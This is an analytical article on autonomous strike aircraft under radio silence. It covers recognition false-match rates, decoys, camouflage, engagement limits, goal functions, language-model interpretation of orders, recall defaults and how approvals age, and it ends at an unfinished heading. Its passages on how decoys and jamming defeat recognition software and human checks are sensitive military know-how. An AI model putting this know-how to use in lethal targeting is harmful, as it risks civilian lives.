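|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 95% |
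| 200 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 47% |

In an area with 10 civilian trucks, almost every match is a radar. In an area with 200, more than half the matches are trucks, although the software makes mistakes at the same rate. For 95 per cent of matches in the busier area to be radars, the software would have to make one-twentieth as many false matches, which might take years of work if it is possible at all. A planner can get the same result in an afternoon by choosing an area with fewer trucks, provided the radars are there.

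Time has a similar effect, because more trucks enter the area during a longer search. Suppose the area holds 10 trucks at the start and 20 more drive in each hour. After one hour the aircraft has looked at 30 trucks, and 86 per cent of its matches are radars. After five hours it has looked at 110 trucks, and the share has fallen to 62 per cent. The same recognition software can therefore be acceptable in one area but not another, or for one hour but not five, so the human choice of area and duration matters as much as the quality of the software.

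In *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, David Jacques (2002) wrote that the rate of false attacks is the density of look-alikes multiplied by the chance that the software mistakes one of them for a target. Engineers can measure that chance in tests, but the density depends on the place. A munition looking for a Scud missile launcher in a desert will make far fewer false attacks than one looking for a command van near a highway junction. Jacques added that earlier analyses had found the rate of false attacks to be the most critical factor in whether such munitions succeed.

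If radars and trucks are spread evenly, enlarging the area does not change the proportion of radars to trucks. But intelligence staff usually have some idea where the radars are. If they expect them in one valley, extending the area beyond it adds trucks and no radars, which lowers the proportion.

The formula also depends on T, which comes from intelligence and may be wrong. If the four radars drove away at midnight, T is zero, the aircraft has no lawful target, and every match is a mistake. With the same 2 per cent error rate, and if the errors are independent, the chance that the aircraft finds at least one false match to attack is about 18 per cent among 10 trucks and 98 per cent among 200.

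Engineers can make the software require a closer match before it reports a target. This lowers f, but it also lowers d. Kish and colleagues calculated the trade-off for a single munition looking for one real target among an average of 25 false ones. The setting with the best chance of hitting the real target hit it 54 per cent of the time and hit a false one 32 per cent of the time. When they capped false attacks at 20 per cent, the chance of hitting the real target fell to 48 per cent. In their set-up a designer or mission planner chooses the cap, so it is another human decision made before launch.

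Their equations also give the effect of a smaller search area. If planners can shrink the area enough to halve the number of false targets and still be sure that it contains the real one, an aircraft at the original setting hits the target 62 per cent of the time and something false 18 per cent of the time. A smaller search area improves both numbers, whereas a stricter setting improves one and worsens the other.

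A limit on the number of weapons reduces the total harm but not the share of shots that hit trucks. In the area with 200 trucks, a jet allowed to fire twice would hit about one truck on average, and a jet allowed to fire six times would hit about three. Sending a second aircraft as a precaution may not help much. Jacques warned that munitions flying the same path in the same direction tend to make the same mistakes, because they approach the same objects from the same side, and he advised planners to vary their routes.

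### Recognition away from the test range

The formula's result is only as accurate as d and f, which staff get from tests. Both numbers can change if the mission takes place where conditions differ from those in the tests. Published research suggests they can change a great deal, though most of it uses public data and civilian software, and armed forces don't publish the figures for the systems they use.

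*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a preprint by a single researcher, tested a standard image-recognition network trained to name 40 models of civilian vehicle in radar images. The network was right 96.8 per cent of the time on new images from the scenes it had trained on, bare soil and sandstone, but 22.8 per cent of the time on images from a factory site, a city and woodland. Random guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time.

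Shaya also found a likely cause. The network had learned the traces each model left in its surroundings, as well as the vehicle itself. In another test, which mixed images from all the scenes, Shaya blacked out every vehicle and trained the network on the background alone, and it still named the right model 63.3 per cent of the time. When Shaya removed the background instead, accuracy on the new scenes rose from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent, so the background had been misleading the network there.

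Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward angle moved further from those in the training images, averaging 57 per cent when the nearest was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. An aircraft that has to approach lower than planned to avoid a missile battery could face this drop in accuracy.

In Shaya's last experiment, the most relevant to civilians, the network had training images at the right angle for most vehicle types but not for a few. It did worse on those few than when no type had such images, 9.0 per cent against 22.4 at the widest gap, and usually labelled them as one of the types that did have them. An air force is likely to have a similar imbalance, with good images of enemy radars and poor ones of local trucks.

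These numbers can't be used directly in the formula, because telling 40 civilian models apart is harder than telling a radar from a truck, and confusing two makes of van would do no harm. A military system may also combine several sensors and look more than once. Still, the experiments show that a score of 97 per cent in one set of places can be almost useless for predicting the score in another.

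Camera images show the same unevenness. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research organization TNO ran one classifier on military vehicles in three public videos from Ukraine. It was right 81 per cent of the time in one, 88 in another and 45 in the third. They attribute the difference to video quality. They had not trained the classifier for the task and had only 289 images, so the averages mean little, but anyone who had tested it only on the first two videos would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the third. They add that more testing can't fully solve this, because a camera can produce an essentially unlimited number of different images and testers can only try a sample.

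Off-the-shelf software performs even worse. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of public detectors on new video from military sites in France and Norway. The best came close to 30 per cent average precision, a score that penalizes both missed objects and false alarms and reaches 100 for a perfect detector. They concluded that training on military images is still crucial. To make the comparison possible, they counted tanks and family cars as one class, "vehicle", so even a perfect score would not have shown that a detector could tell a tank from a car.

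Camouflage lowers d. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026), detectors trained on vehicles in the open did much worse when branches, netting or special coatings and covers hid the vehicles. Using image generators to add camouflage to the training pictures recovered 20 points of average precision for branches and 14 for netting, but only about 4 for multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor at once. All these pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles would look much smaller from a jet several kilometres away.

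The aircraft could be set to hold fire whenever an image looks unlike its training data, but an approval shouldn't depend on this safeguard until somebody has shown that the method for spotting such images works in the conditions of the mission. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) reports a test of one method on radar pictures of vehicles. It flagged pure noise every time, as it should, but it also flagged many images that the classifiers handled well. On one set of images from a steeper angle, the classifier with the most flags was the most accurate. The method was a poor guide to whether the software was working outside its task, though other methods may do better.

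If the invented false-match rate rises from 2 to 10 per cent because the local trucks differ from those in the tests, the share of matches that are real targets falls from 95 to 78 per cent in the area with 10 trucks, and from 47 to 15 per cent in the area with 200. A small, quiet area therefore also gives some protection against software that performs worse than its tests suggested.

### Decoys

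Trucks can resemble radars by accident, and an enemy can also build decoys to resemble them. Russia buys full-size inflatable aircraft, tanks and air-defence systems from China, some for only a few hundred dollars, according to El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Telegraph. The makers advertise that some models imitate the heat and radio emissions of the real equipment, but nobody seems to have tested these claims in public. Realitatea's *Rusia trimite tancuri gonflabile pe front* puts the imports at no less than 10 billion roubles, about 111 million euros.

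Some decoys appear to be meant to fool software in particular. Russian troops have put mannequins in uniform and mock machine guns on pickup trucks along roads in occupied Ukraine, where Ukraine reportedly flies drones that use machine vision to pick out targets. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* also reports that there is no reliable data on whether this works.

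People fall for decoys as well. In January 2026 a Russian drone unit hit what looked like an F-16 fighter at a Ukrainian airfield, and some Russians celebrated. According to Večernji list's *Neugodno iznenađenje* (2026), the drone's own video showed a dummy with sagging wings and an air intake of the wrong shape, and the unit later admitted it was a dummy. A person watching a live picture can spot such flaws but may still miss them.

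In the formula, a decoy is a look-alike with a very high false-match rate. If the enemy adds four good decoys to the quiet area with 10 trucks, and the software matches them as often as real radars, the share of matches that are real targets drops from 95 to 49 per cent. Changing the area will not help if the decoys are parked beside the radars. Whoever places the decoys therefore also decides where some of the missiles go. A strike on an inflatable radar mostly wastes a missile, but it can kill people if the decoy stands near a village.

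### What the limits leave out

In the example of the refugees who stopped for the night beside the radar, every limit is satisfied at 02:00. The radar is inside the geofence, the time window is open, the sensor pattern matches and the jet has a weapon left. The case also counts as a success in the formula, because the match is correct. Yet the strike would kill the refugees, because none of the limits depends on who is next to the radar.

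Limits on area, time and target class leave out much that matters in an attack. A radar's crew may be trying to surrender, or the commander's own side may have captured the radar an hour ago. A radar that was worth a risk to nearby houses at 20:00 may matter much less once the rest of the air defence has collapsed.

Planners can try to add conditions, such as "do not fire if there are people within 200 metres". Moyes describes this kind of rule as a target profile with an "unless" and finds several faults in it. The law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, but a list of protected patterns protects only what the sensors can identify. An ambulance with mud over its markings would not be protected, and refugees asleep under tarpaulins might not register as people. If fighters learned that a red cross makes weapons hold fire, they would have a reason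 to paint one on their trucks. Moyes is also concerned that commanders who trust such a rule would approve strikes they would otherwise refuse, and he suggests that they estimate civilian harm as if the rule did not exist. He is less worried about simple cases, such as a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft crosses its line of fire.

On that view, an "unless" condition is a useful extra safeguard but can't justify an approval that would be wrong without it. Losing contact further weakens the case for firing. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) considers a drone that normally relies on its own recognition software, an operator and other intelligence sources together. If communications fail, the drone's own sensors alone may not be enough to justify a strike, and it may have to withdraw. For a mission under radio silence, planners know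 in advance that the operator's confirmation will be missing.

If refugees might use a road, planners setting the limits can move the permitted area away from it, close the time window before the hour when people usually stop for the night, or rule out a target class for that mission. The aircraft still could not recognize a refugee column, but it would be less likely to fire near one.

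## Can a commander's intent be written for an aircraft that cannot ask?

An engagement envelope covers only what planners thought of before take-off. Armies have long had the same problem with people, because a subordinate who loses contact may find that the plan no longer fits. They address it with commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. A subordinate who knows the purpose can abandon the plan and still work toward that result.

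In *Commander's Intent for Machines*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, Corbett (2025) argues that uncrewed systems still need a rigid mission plan and cannot change their tasks without a person when the mission changes. He proposes that AI software read a version of the commander's intent and turn it into tasks a machine can carry out. *Meaningful human command* (2023) treats a related idea, *advance control directives*, as a way for people to command autonomous systems before deployment.

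### What a pilot would do with the order

Suppose the commander of the invented mission writes: "Keep the radar in the valley from tracking our transports, which cross at 03:00. Do not harm the villagers."

A pilot who arrives at 02:00 might find the crew driving the radar out of the valley on its truck. The pilot could let it go, because a radar that has left can't track the transports. If a second radar of another model has appeared on the ridge, the pilot might attack that one, or at least report it. If refugees have stopped beside the road, the pilot would understand that the commander doesn't want them killed either, although they aren't villagers. The order mentions none of these cases, so the pilot works them out from the order's purpose and a general sense of what people mean.

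Even two officers can read the same statement of intent and draw different conclusions. But a commander can ask a pilot before take-off, "What will you do if the radar has moved?", and correct a bad answer. Any intent written for software needs a similar rehearsal.

### The order as fixed rules

The simplest way to write the commander's intent for the aircraft is as a list of conditions. For example, the jet may fire at this model of radar, inside the valley, at least 500 metres from the village, between 01:45 and 02:15, with no more than two missiles.

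This version no longer states the purpose. The jet will attack the radar even as the radar drives away, and it will ignore the second radar on the ridge. If the refugees are 600 metres from the village, it will fire beside them. Added rules have the same kind of side effects as "unless" conditions. If planners forbid shots at a moving radar, for example, the enemy can protect it by keeping it moving.

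Elands, Huizing and colleagues, researchers at the Dutch organization TNO, assessed this approach in a 2019 article for the journal *Militaire Spectator*. They say that people can easily read encoded rules of engagement and can generally tell when a system has broken one. However, the rules would have to cover every situation, which is hardly feasible, and they can conflict. If the radar is parked in the village, protecting the transports and sparing the villagers require opposite actions, so the list needs another rule to decide between them. The researchers also note that rules of engagement from the political level often need further interpretation by the forces that apply them.

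The U.S. Air Force flight-tested fixed rules in a programme called Golden Horde. It modified Small Diameter Bombs to exchange data by radio after release and divide targets among themselves. A mission planner loaded the rules of engagement beforehand, along with a list of "plays", set behaviours that the group switches on or off under defined conditions. According to Janes, the system can choose only from these plays and cannot violate its rules of engagement. This means it would also follow any bad rules it was given.

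In the first test, on 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two bombs. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that the bombs' seekers detected a GPS jammer, that the software checked the preloaded rules and ranked the jammer below other targets, and that the bombs then identified the two highest-priority targets. But an improper software load kept the guidance commands from reaching the navigation system, so both bombs hit a fail-safe target location instead.

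The rules worked in the test, and the fault was in the connection between two pieces of software. A jet can carry its weapons home when something goes wrong, but a bomb that has left the aircraft has to come down somewhere, so its default rule must specify where. Anyone who approves a strike with such weapons is also approving an impact at that place hours later, whatever is there by then.

AFRL (2021) reported that the team fixed the fault for the second test, in February 2021, in which four bombs identified a target that appeared during the flight and struck several targets at coordinated times. In the third, that May, two F-16s released six bombs, and a ground station sent them a new high-priority target in flight. AFRL (2021) counted all three of that test's objectives as met. The bombs were not under radio silence, since they depended on messages to one another and, in the last test,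 from the ground. The laboratory published no figures on how often the rules led to a sensible choice. It had already stated that it did not intend to field the technology on this bomb, and after the flights the programme moved to a simulation environment called the Colosseum.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, studied aircraft that lose contact in an earlier programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE). After a first phase in simulation, two contractor teams selected about 20 autonomous behaviours, and DARPA (2016) described an interface that one person could use to supervise a team of aircraft. UPI reported that in 2018 test flights in Arizona, the mission commander directed the drones until communications counted as degraded or cut off. The drones then carried on with minimal communication. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal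 Human Commands* (2018) reports that they shared information, divided the mission's objectives among themselves and responded to unexpected threats.

In the final demonstration in February 2019, six RQ-23 Tigershark drones flew alongside as many as 14 simulated aircraft. According to DARPA (2019), they completed their objectives even with communications offline and GPS unavailable. This is the agency's own assessment, and it published no success rates with it. The drones showed that they could rearrange a plan to reach goals that people had given them. The published accounts don't describe a test in which a goal had stopped making sense, which is what the pilot faces when the radar drives away.

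DARPA transferred CODE to the U.S. Navy, and General Atomics flew the software on an Avenger jet in 2020. The Navy's plan-following test in September 2026 also used an Avenger. The public demonstrations still show jets carrying out plans, and Corbett's complaint about rigid plans largely applies.

### The order as weighted goals

Elands and colleagues wanted something closer to human judgment, so they proposed a goal function, a formula that adds up several goals, each weighted by its importance. Their example is a self-driving car that balances travel time, comfort, environmental impact and road safety. The software estimates the current situation, predicts the result of each possible action and takes the one with the highest total.

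In their scheme the commander sets only some of the weights. The legislature sets the ethical and legal goals, which should apply to any operation. The government and the military authorities set the strategic goals and the rules of engagement. The commander then writes a mission goal function that must comply with both. The aim is for the system to decide as qualified people would if they had enough time and information.

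For the radar, a goal function could look like this, with invented numbers:

score of firing = 100 × (fall in the chance that the radar tracks the transports) − 20 × (expected civilian deaths) − 10 × (missiles used)

Unlike the list of rules, the goal function preserves the purpose of the order. Holding fire scores zero, so the jet fires one missile only if doing so scores above zero. If the radar is in place and working, a strike might cut the chance of tracking from 90 to 20 per cent, so the score is 70 − 10 = 60 and the jet fires. If the radar is driving away, the chance might already be 10 per cent and a strike would cut it only to 2, so the score is 8 − 10 = −2 and the jet holds fire.

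The refugees are a harder case. Suppose the jet's sensors give a 30 per cent chance that some shapes under tarpaulins are people, and five of them would die in a strike. The expected number of deaths is 1.5, which subtracts 30 points at the commander's weight of 20 per civilian death. The score is still positive, at 30, so the jet fires. With a weight above 40, it would have held. The choice of weight decides whether the refugees live in this case, yet few commanders could explain at 20:00 why 20 was right and 45 was wrong.

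The result also depends on how the software handles uncertainty. Elands and colleagues mention two options, averaging the possible outcomes or making the worst one as good as possible. If the software uses the worst case for the shapes, it subtracts 100 points for five deaths, the score is −40 and the jet holds fire. But if it uses the worst case for everything, it will never fire, because any missile can miss. Somebody has to decide which uncertainties to treat cautiously, and that decision can matter as much as the weights.

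Anything without a term in the formula has no effect on the score, even a hospital generator on the same power line. A pilot who saw the shapes would probably look again from another angle, but the jet can do so only if planners have listed a second look among its possible actions and given the software a way to value it. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019), which builds on the same idea of ethical goal functions, warns that short summaries of human values carry their usual meaning only within a human cultural context. It proposes adding much more of that context to the formula, which makes the formula harder to write and check.

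Supporters can answer that commanders already trade military gain against civilian harm, and that a formula only makes them do it openly. Elands and colleagues count this as an advantage, since courts, allies and campaigners could inspect the ethical part of the function. They also let the commander test before the mission how the system would act in hypothetical situations, much as a commander rehearses with a pilot. This works for a silent aircraft because it takes place on the ground. A planner who tried the case of refugees under tarpaulins at 20:00 would find the problem with the weight of 20.

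Other safeguards in their scheme require contact. The system explains its chosen course of action so that the commander can approve or veto it, and somebody can abort the mission if the system performs badly. Under radio silence, nobody can veto a course of action that the software works out in flight, so the weights in the goal function have to be right before launch. The researchers also suggest combining the goal function with some hard-coded rules, a "red line" that no score can override. This might score slightly worse in some situations, but people would understand the system's behaviour more easily. For a silent aircraft, the combination looks better than a goal function alone.

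### Do people's instructions match their decisions?

A goal function relies on people being able to state in advance what they would want later. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues at TNO tested a version of this idea in medicine, where they could create hard choices without weapons. They asked seven health professionals to sort simulated pandemic patients into intensive care, an ordinary ward or home treatment, with too few beds for everyone. In one condition, the participants first filled in a questionnaire on whether age, profession, gender and family situation should affect priority. Software then sorted all the patients according to the answers of the participants, who could only watch.

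The software gave each patient 3, 2 or 1 points for severe, average or mild symptoms, and added or subtracted a quarter of a point for each social factor the participant had chosen to count. Patients who scored 2.5 or more went to intensive care, and those who scored from 1.5 up to 2.5 went to the ward. These adjustments could outweigh the severity of symptoms. If a participant gave priority on all four factors, a severely ill patient with none of the preferred traits scored 2 and went to the ward, while a patient with average symptoms and three of the traits scored 2.5 and got an intensive-care bed. When two patients tied for the last bed, the software gave it to the first one, although the questionnaire had not asked about ties.

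All the professionals found this arrangement uncomfortable and stressed that they could not overrule the software. Several trusted the software because it followed their answers, though one added that trusting it didn't mean agreeing with every decision. They also did not feel responsible for its decisions. A commander who had approved a silent strike would be in a similar position and would have even less to watch.

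Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) published a larger follow-up with 21 participants from outside medicine. When the software worked alone on instructions given beforehand, its decisions followed the medical guidelines less often, and fewer patients survived, than when it only advised people or shared the patients with them. Its results did not differ significantly from those of people working without help. Participants felt less moral strain when the software decided, but they rated their own control about the same in every version, so a commander's feeling of control may be a poor guide to how much control the commander has.

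Many participants also learned to break the guidelines for one patient to serve the guidelines' purpose. For example, they sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward and kept the intensive-care bed for someone sicker who might arrive later. This improved their compliance with the guidelines over the whole group. A good subordinate uses a commander's intent in the same way, but the software could not adjust when people changed their goals like this.

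The values participants stated in the questionnaire also showed no relationship to their choices, even when they sorted the patients themselves. The researchers think their way of eliciting values was unsuitable, and suggest that abstract questions may not stir the emotions that real cases do. If so, a commander who sets weights at a desk may choose differently when looking at refugees on a screen.

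These were small simulations with simple software, and sorting patients differs greatly from attacking a radar. But *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* reported a similar result in simulated firefighting with 72 participants. Human control was higher when the software had less autonomy.

TNO's position has since become more cautious. In *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (2024), Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, including Elands, list goal functions as one method among several, alongside fixed rules and learning from examples that people select. They argue that no single method suits every system, and that people should keep revising a system's behaviour based on feedback from its use. A jet under radio silence can supply that feedback only after it lands, so the revisions help the next mission.

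### The order as plain language

Since 2025, most new work on this problem has used large language models, which can take the commander's sentence as written. *Team Players*, a February 2026 trade article from Maritime Magazines, reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants an "orchestrator" that accepts plain language about desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities. *Synthesized Command & Control*, a proposal from the National Defense University, would embed the commander's intent and limits in the AI system itself instead of relying on people to step in occasionally.

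Given the order about the radar, a language model might produce a sensible plan to find the radar in the valley, destroy it before 03:00 and stay clear of the village. The plan would contain two choices that the commander did not make. It would replace "keep from tracking" with "destroy", though jamming might also have worked. It would also replace "the villagers" with an area on the map, which excludes the refugees on the road. Both errors look like ordinary paraphrase, so a hurried reader could easily miss them.

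Developers treat such gaps in opposite ways. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a planner for spacecraft that approach one another, instructs its language model to fill in only the fields that the command explicitly supports and leave the rest blank. Later planning stages must keep the filled-in fields unchanged. The blanks are useful for approval before launch because they show mission planners what the order left out. In the radar example, the field for what to do if the radar has gone would be empty, and somebody could ask the commander at 20:00.

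OrbitTAMP's test was narrow, however. The developers first wrote the correct specification for each mission and then generated a matching command from templates, so they knew what the model should extract. The test missions were new, but the commands were in the same style of language used during development. The test therefore did not show whether the model could interpret an officer's order written in a hurry and full of local shorthand.

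*Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025) takes the other approach. Its planner receives only high-level intent and works out the steps, while a drone surveys the ground for a robot vehicle. In *Maritime Mission Planning for Unmanned Surface Vessel using Large Language Model* (2025), Ud Din, Akram and colleagues had a model such as GPT-4 turn orders into plans for an uncrewed vessel and revise the plans when the vessel's controllers reported a problem. They tested this only in simulation. *Tactical Decision for Multi-UGV Confrontation with a Vision-Language Model-Based Commander* (2025) makes the model the central commander of a group of ground vehicles.

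A model that fills gaps in flight could handle the refugees better than a list of rules, which is the best argument for this approach. It has learned a great deal of ordinary knowledge from text, including what refugees are and why a commander would want to spare them. But the model would interpret the order at 02:00, and the commander would have approved only its wording. The commander could rehearse some cases beforehand, but a language model can respond differently to a slight change in the scene or the wording, so a good answer in rehearsal at 20:00 does not guarantee the same answer over the valley.

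It therefore matters a great deal when the model interprets the order. If it turns the order into a plan before launch, people can read and correct the plan, but the jet then follows it with all the faults of fixed rules. If it interprets the order during the flight, the jet can adapt, but nobody checks the interpretation. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) envisages central roles for language models in planning and decision-making, but judged their abilities still limited in October 2025. The models have improved quickly since then, so that judgment may already be dated. Better models would make fewer mistakes in the air, but there would still be nobody to check their interpretations.

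### What the aircraft does when no message comes

Whichever form the order takes, planners also need a default rule for what the aircraft does if no message arrives on its receive-only link. It can strike unless somebody recalls it, or return unless somebody confirms the strike.

The precedent for returning comes from the American nuclear bomber force. In the late 1950s Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, adopted a procedure it first called "fail safe" and later "positive control". On a warning of attack, bombers could take off and fly towards their targets as far as a set point outside enemy territory. There they turned back unless they received a coded order to continue, which the crew checked against codes they carried, so a bomber whose radio failed would also return.

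This let commanders launch on a warning that might be false without committing themselves to war. But an enemy who blocked the order would also stop the attack. From 1961 the command kept an aircraft with a battle staff in the air around the clock, partly so that the staff could send the order if an attack destroyed the headquarters on the ground.

For the radar, the two defaults lead to different mistakes. Suppose an air force plans 100 such missions, and in 10 of them a change after launch makes the strike wrong. Headquarters learns of the change in 5 of those 10 and recalls the aircraft or withholds the confirmation. The table shows the average results, again with invented numbers.

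| Situation | Default rule | Justified strikes | Mistaken strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of messages arrive | Strike unless recalled | 90 | 6 |
| 80% of messages arrive | Return unless confirmed | 72 | 4 |
| 20% of messages arrive | Strike unless recalled | 90 | 9 |
| 20% of messages arrive | Return unless confirmed | 18 | 1 |
| 80% arrive, but headquarters never learns of a change | Strike unless recalled | 90 | 10 |
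| 80% arrive, but headquarters never learns of a change | Return unless confirmed | 72 | 8 |

With "strike unless recalled", jamming does not reduce the number of justified strikes, but it makes the recall less useful as it increases, and mistaken strikes rise from 6 to 9. With "return unless confirmed", jamming prevents most strikes, but the proportion that are mistaken stays at about 1 in 19. An enemy with good jammers can therefore disable the human check under the first rule and save the radar under the second.

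In the last two rows, headquarters learns nothing new, and 10 per cent of strikes are mistaken under either rule. Better radios would not lower that share, because the confirming message only repeats the decision made at 20:00. By requiring the message, the air force loses 18 justified strikes to jamming for no benefit. The comparison with nuclear bombers does not hold here, because their order to proceed would have carried a decision that nobody had made when they took off. For the radar, the commander has already decided, so a confirmation is useful only if somebody has looked again, for example at a satellite picture taken at 00:30. An air force could forbid confirmations without fresh information about the target.

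Headquarters could use a receive-only link to send more than a yes or no, such as a new boundary, a later closing time or a different target, as the ground station did in the third Golden Horde test. Short messages are easier to protect, because the transmitter can spread a few characters over a wide band or a longer time. The aircraft can also check a code to reject a forged order. Headquarters can repeat a message, since it will get no acknowledgement. If each attempt had an even chance of arriving, at least one of five would get through 97 per cent of the time, provided the attempts were independent. However, a jammer near the target that blocks one attempt will probably block the others too.

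Planners can avoid some of the jamming by placing the confirmation point before the enemy's defences, as Strategic Air Command did. The aircraft then does not fly through those defences if the strike is not confirmed. But more time passes between the confirmation and the strike. If the jet in the invented mission needed its message by 00:45, headquarters would send it before the refugees stopped beside the radar at 01:00. An air force could use both rules, requiring a confirmation before the border and accepting a recall after it for as long as the link works.

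Turning back also carries a risk that the bombers did not face in the same form, because other people may depend on the strike. If the jet receives no message and turns back, it can't report this without breaking radio silence, and at 03:00 the transports fly into range of a working radar. Headquarters would have to find out some other way, perhaps by listening for the radar's own signals. Commanders who worry about this will prefer "strike unless recalled", and that may be reasonable for a fixed military site far from any houses. The case for requiring a fresh confirmation is stronger for a mobile radar, because fixed rules or weights may give the wrong result for the scene around it.

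## How does an approval go out of date between launch and strike?

Confirming a strike helps headquarters only if someone has looked at the target again, and the value of a second look depends on how fast the situation changes. Planners have to track both the age of the intelligence, which is the time since anyone last observed the target and its surroundings, and the age of the decision, which is the time since a person with authority last judged that the strike should go ahead. In the invented mission, suppose analysts last saw the radar in a satellite picture taken at 17:00. The commander approved the strike at 20:00, so when the jet fires at 02:00, the intelligence is nine hours old and the decision is six hours old.

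The intelligence can be out of date when the decision is recent, and the decision can be out of date when the intelligence is recent. A commander with a working link could approve the strike at 01:55 from the 17:00 picture, though the radar might have left at dusk. Or a satellite might show the radar in place at 01:30, after the two governments had agreed a ceasefire at midnight. A new picture updates the intelligence, but the decision is renewed only when an officer who has seen the picture and knows about the ceasefire decides again.

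### What can change in a few hours

A mobile target can drive away. A target that stays can change hands or purpose, for example if the commander's own troops capture the radar or a barracks becomes a shelter. Civilians can arrive, like the refugees who stop beside the radar at 01:00. The military need can end, for instance if the transports the strike was meant to protect never take off. A ceasefire can make a strike wrong even if nothing at the target has changed.

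A ceasefire can lead commanders to change a strike order while aircraft are in the air. On 24 June 2025, hours after a ceasefire between Israel and Iran was due to take effect, Israeli jets were flying to attack Iran in response to missiles that Israel said Iran had fired. President Trump telephoned Israel's prime minister, and Israel reduced the attack to a single radar site. The crews could confirm the new order, which an uncrewed aircraft under radio silence could not have done.

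### How far can the target have gone?

A target with a top speed of v kilometres per hour can be at most vt kilometres from where it was seen t hours ago, so it lies somewhere in a circle of area π(vt)². The table uses an invented top speed of 20 km/h.

| Time since the last sighting | Farthest the target can be | Area of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 km | 79 square km |
| 1 hour | 20 km | 1,257 square km |
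| 3 hours | 60 km | 11,310 square km |
| 9 hours | 180 km | 101,788 square km |

The area a mobile radar could be in grows with the square of the time since it was last located, so three times the delay gives nine times the area. If planners draw a box of 10 by 10 kilometres around the radar's last known position, a radar moving at 20 km/h can reach the edge in 15 minutes. After nine hours, it could be anywhere in a circle about the size of Iceland.

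If the jet flies at 800 km/h and its sensors cover a strip 10 kilometres wide, it can search about 2,700 square kilometres in 20 minutes. That is enough for the one-hour circle but less than a quarter of the three-hour one. A bigger area also holds more civilian trucks that the software could mistake for a radar.

The circle covers everywhere the target could be, which is often a much larger area than where it is likely to be. If the radar can leave only by the single road through the valley, after three hours it is somewhere on at most 120 kilometres of road, which the jet can fly along in nine minutes. The circle is an even worse guide when the target moves predictably. A crew that drives between the same two sites, setting up at dusk and leaving at dawn, is easier to find from a week of records than from one sighting an hour ago.

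The model can also underestimate how out of date an approval is. On a motorway the truck might do 80 km/h, which makes the circle 16 times larger. A building has a speed of zero, so the circle's area stays at zero, although the people inside and what they do there can change completely.

### How long does an approval still fit?

A second model covers changes of every kind. Suppose the facts that matter to the approval change at a constant rate k per hour, so that the chance of a change in any short interval is k times its length. The approval still fits at time t only if nothing has changed in any of the intervals before it, which gives:

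chance that the approval still fits = e^(−kt)

With an invented rate of k = 0.02 relevant changes per hour, or one every 50 hours on average, the chance that nothing relevant has changed is 89 per cent after six hours and 79 per cent after twelve.

If changes at the target and changes in the need or the orders happen independently, planners can count the first from the time of the last picture and the second from the time of approval, then combine the two risks. Suppose observable changes at the target happen at a rate of 0.017 per hour and changes in the need or the orders at 0.003 per hour. For a strike at 02:00, with a picture taken at 17:00 and approval given at 20:00, the chance that the approval still fits is 84 per cent. Counting both kinds of change from 20:00 would overstate that chance at 89 per cent. If headquarters studies a new picture taken at 00:30 and finds nothing changed,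 the chance rises to 96 per cent.

An air force could estimate k, the hourly rate at which approvals go out of date, from its own records. If crews in radio contact with their aircraft called off 8 of every 100 strikes four hours after approval because something had changed, k would be about 0.021. The true rate would be higher, since crews don't notice every change.

A constant rate poorly describes places that change on a daily cycle, because e^(−kt) only falls, while a school fills in the morning and empties in the afternoon. For a target next to a school, an approval given at 20:00 may fit well at 02:00, badly at 09:00 and well again the next night, so the hour of the strike matters more than the time elapsed. The rate also jumps when bombing starts, because families flee and military units scatter. The risks are far from independent, since if a force has fifty silent aircraft in the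 air, a ceasefire makes all fifty approvals wrong at once.

The model also starts at 100 per cent. It assumes that the approval was right when somebody gave it.

### A missile that had to find its ship

Two of the following three cases involve cruise missiles and one involves a crewed bomber. None involves an uncrewed combat aircraft under radio silence, but in all three people relied on information that could be out of date when the weapon arrived.

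The U.S. Navy fielded an anti-ship version of its Tomahawk cruise missile in the early 1980s. The missile could fly about 450 kilometres at roughly 880 km/h, so at full range it took half an hour to arrive. A warship at 30 knots (56 km/h) could travel 28 kilometres in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,400 square kilometres. If the report of its position was already an hour old at launch, the circle grew to almost 22,000 square kilometres.

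The missile therefore had to fly a search pattern over the area where planners expected the ship, using a radar seeker and a receiver that detected ships' own radars. A ship is easy to pick out against open sea, but telling a destroyer from a tanker is much harder, and the waters where navies meet are often full of merchant ships. The Navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s without having fired it in combat. The Soviet fleet it was built to fight had largely gone by then, and the difficulty of targeting at such distances had also been a long-standing complaint.

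The Navy has been bringing back an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk with a new seeker, and controllers can redirect newer Tomahawks in flight by satellite link. The invented jet flies for four hours, eight times as long as the old missile, so it would need in-flight updates even more.

### The embassy in Belgrade

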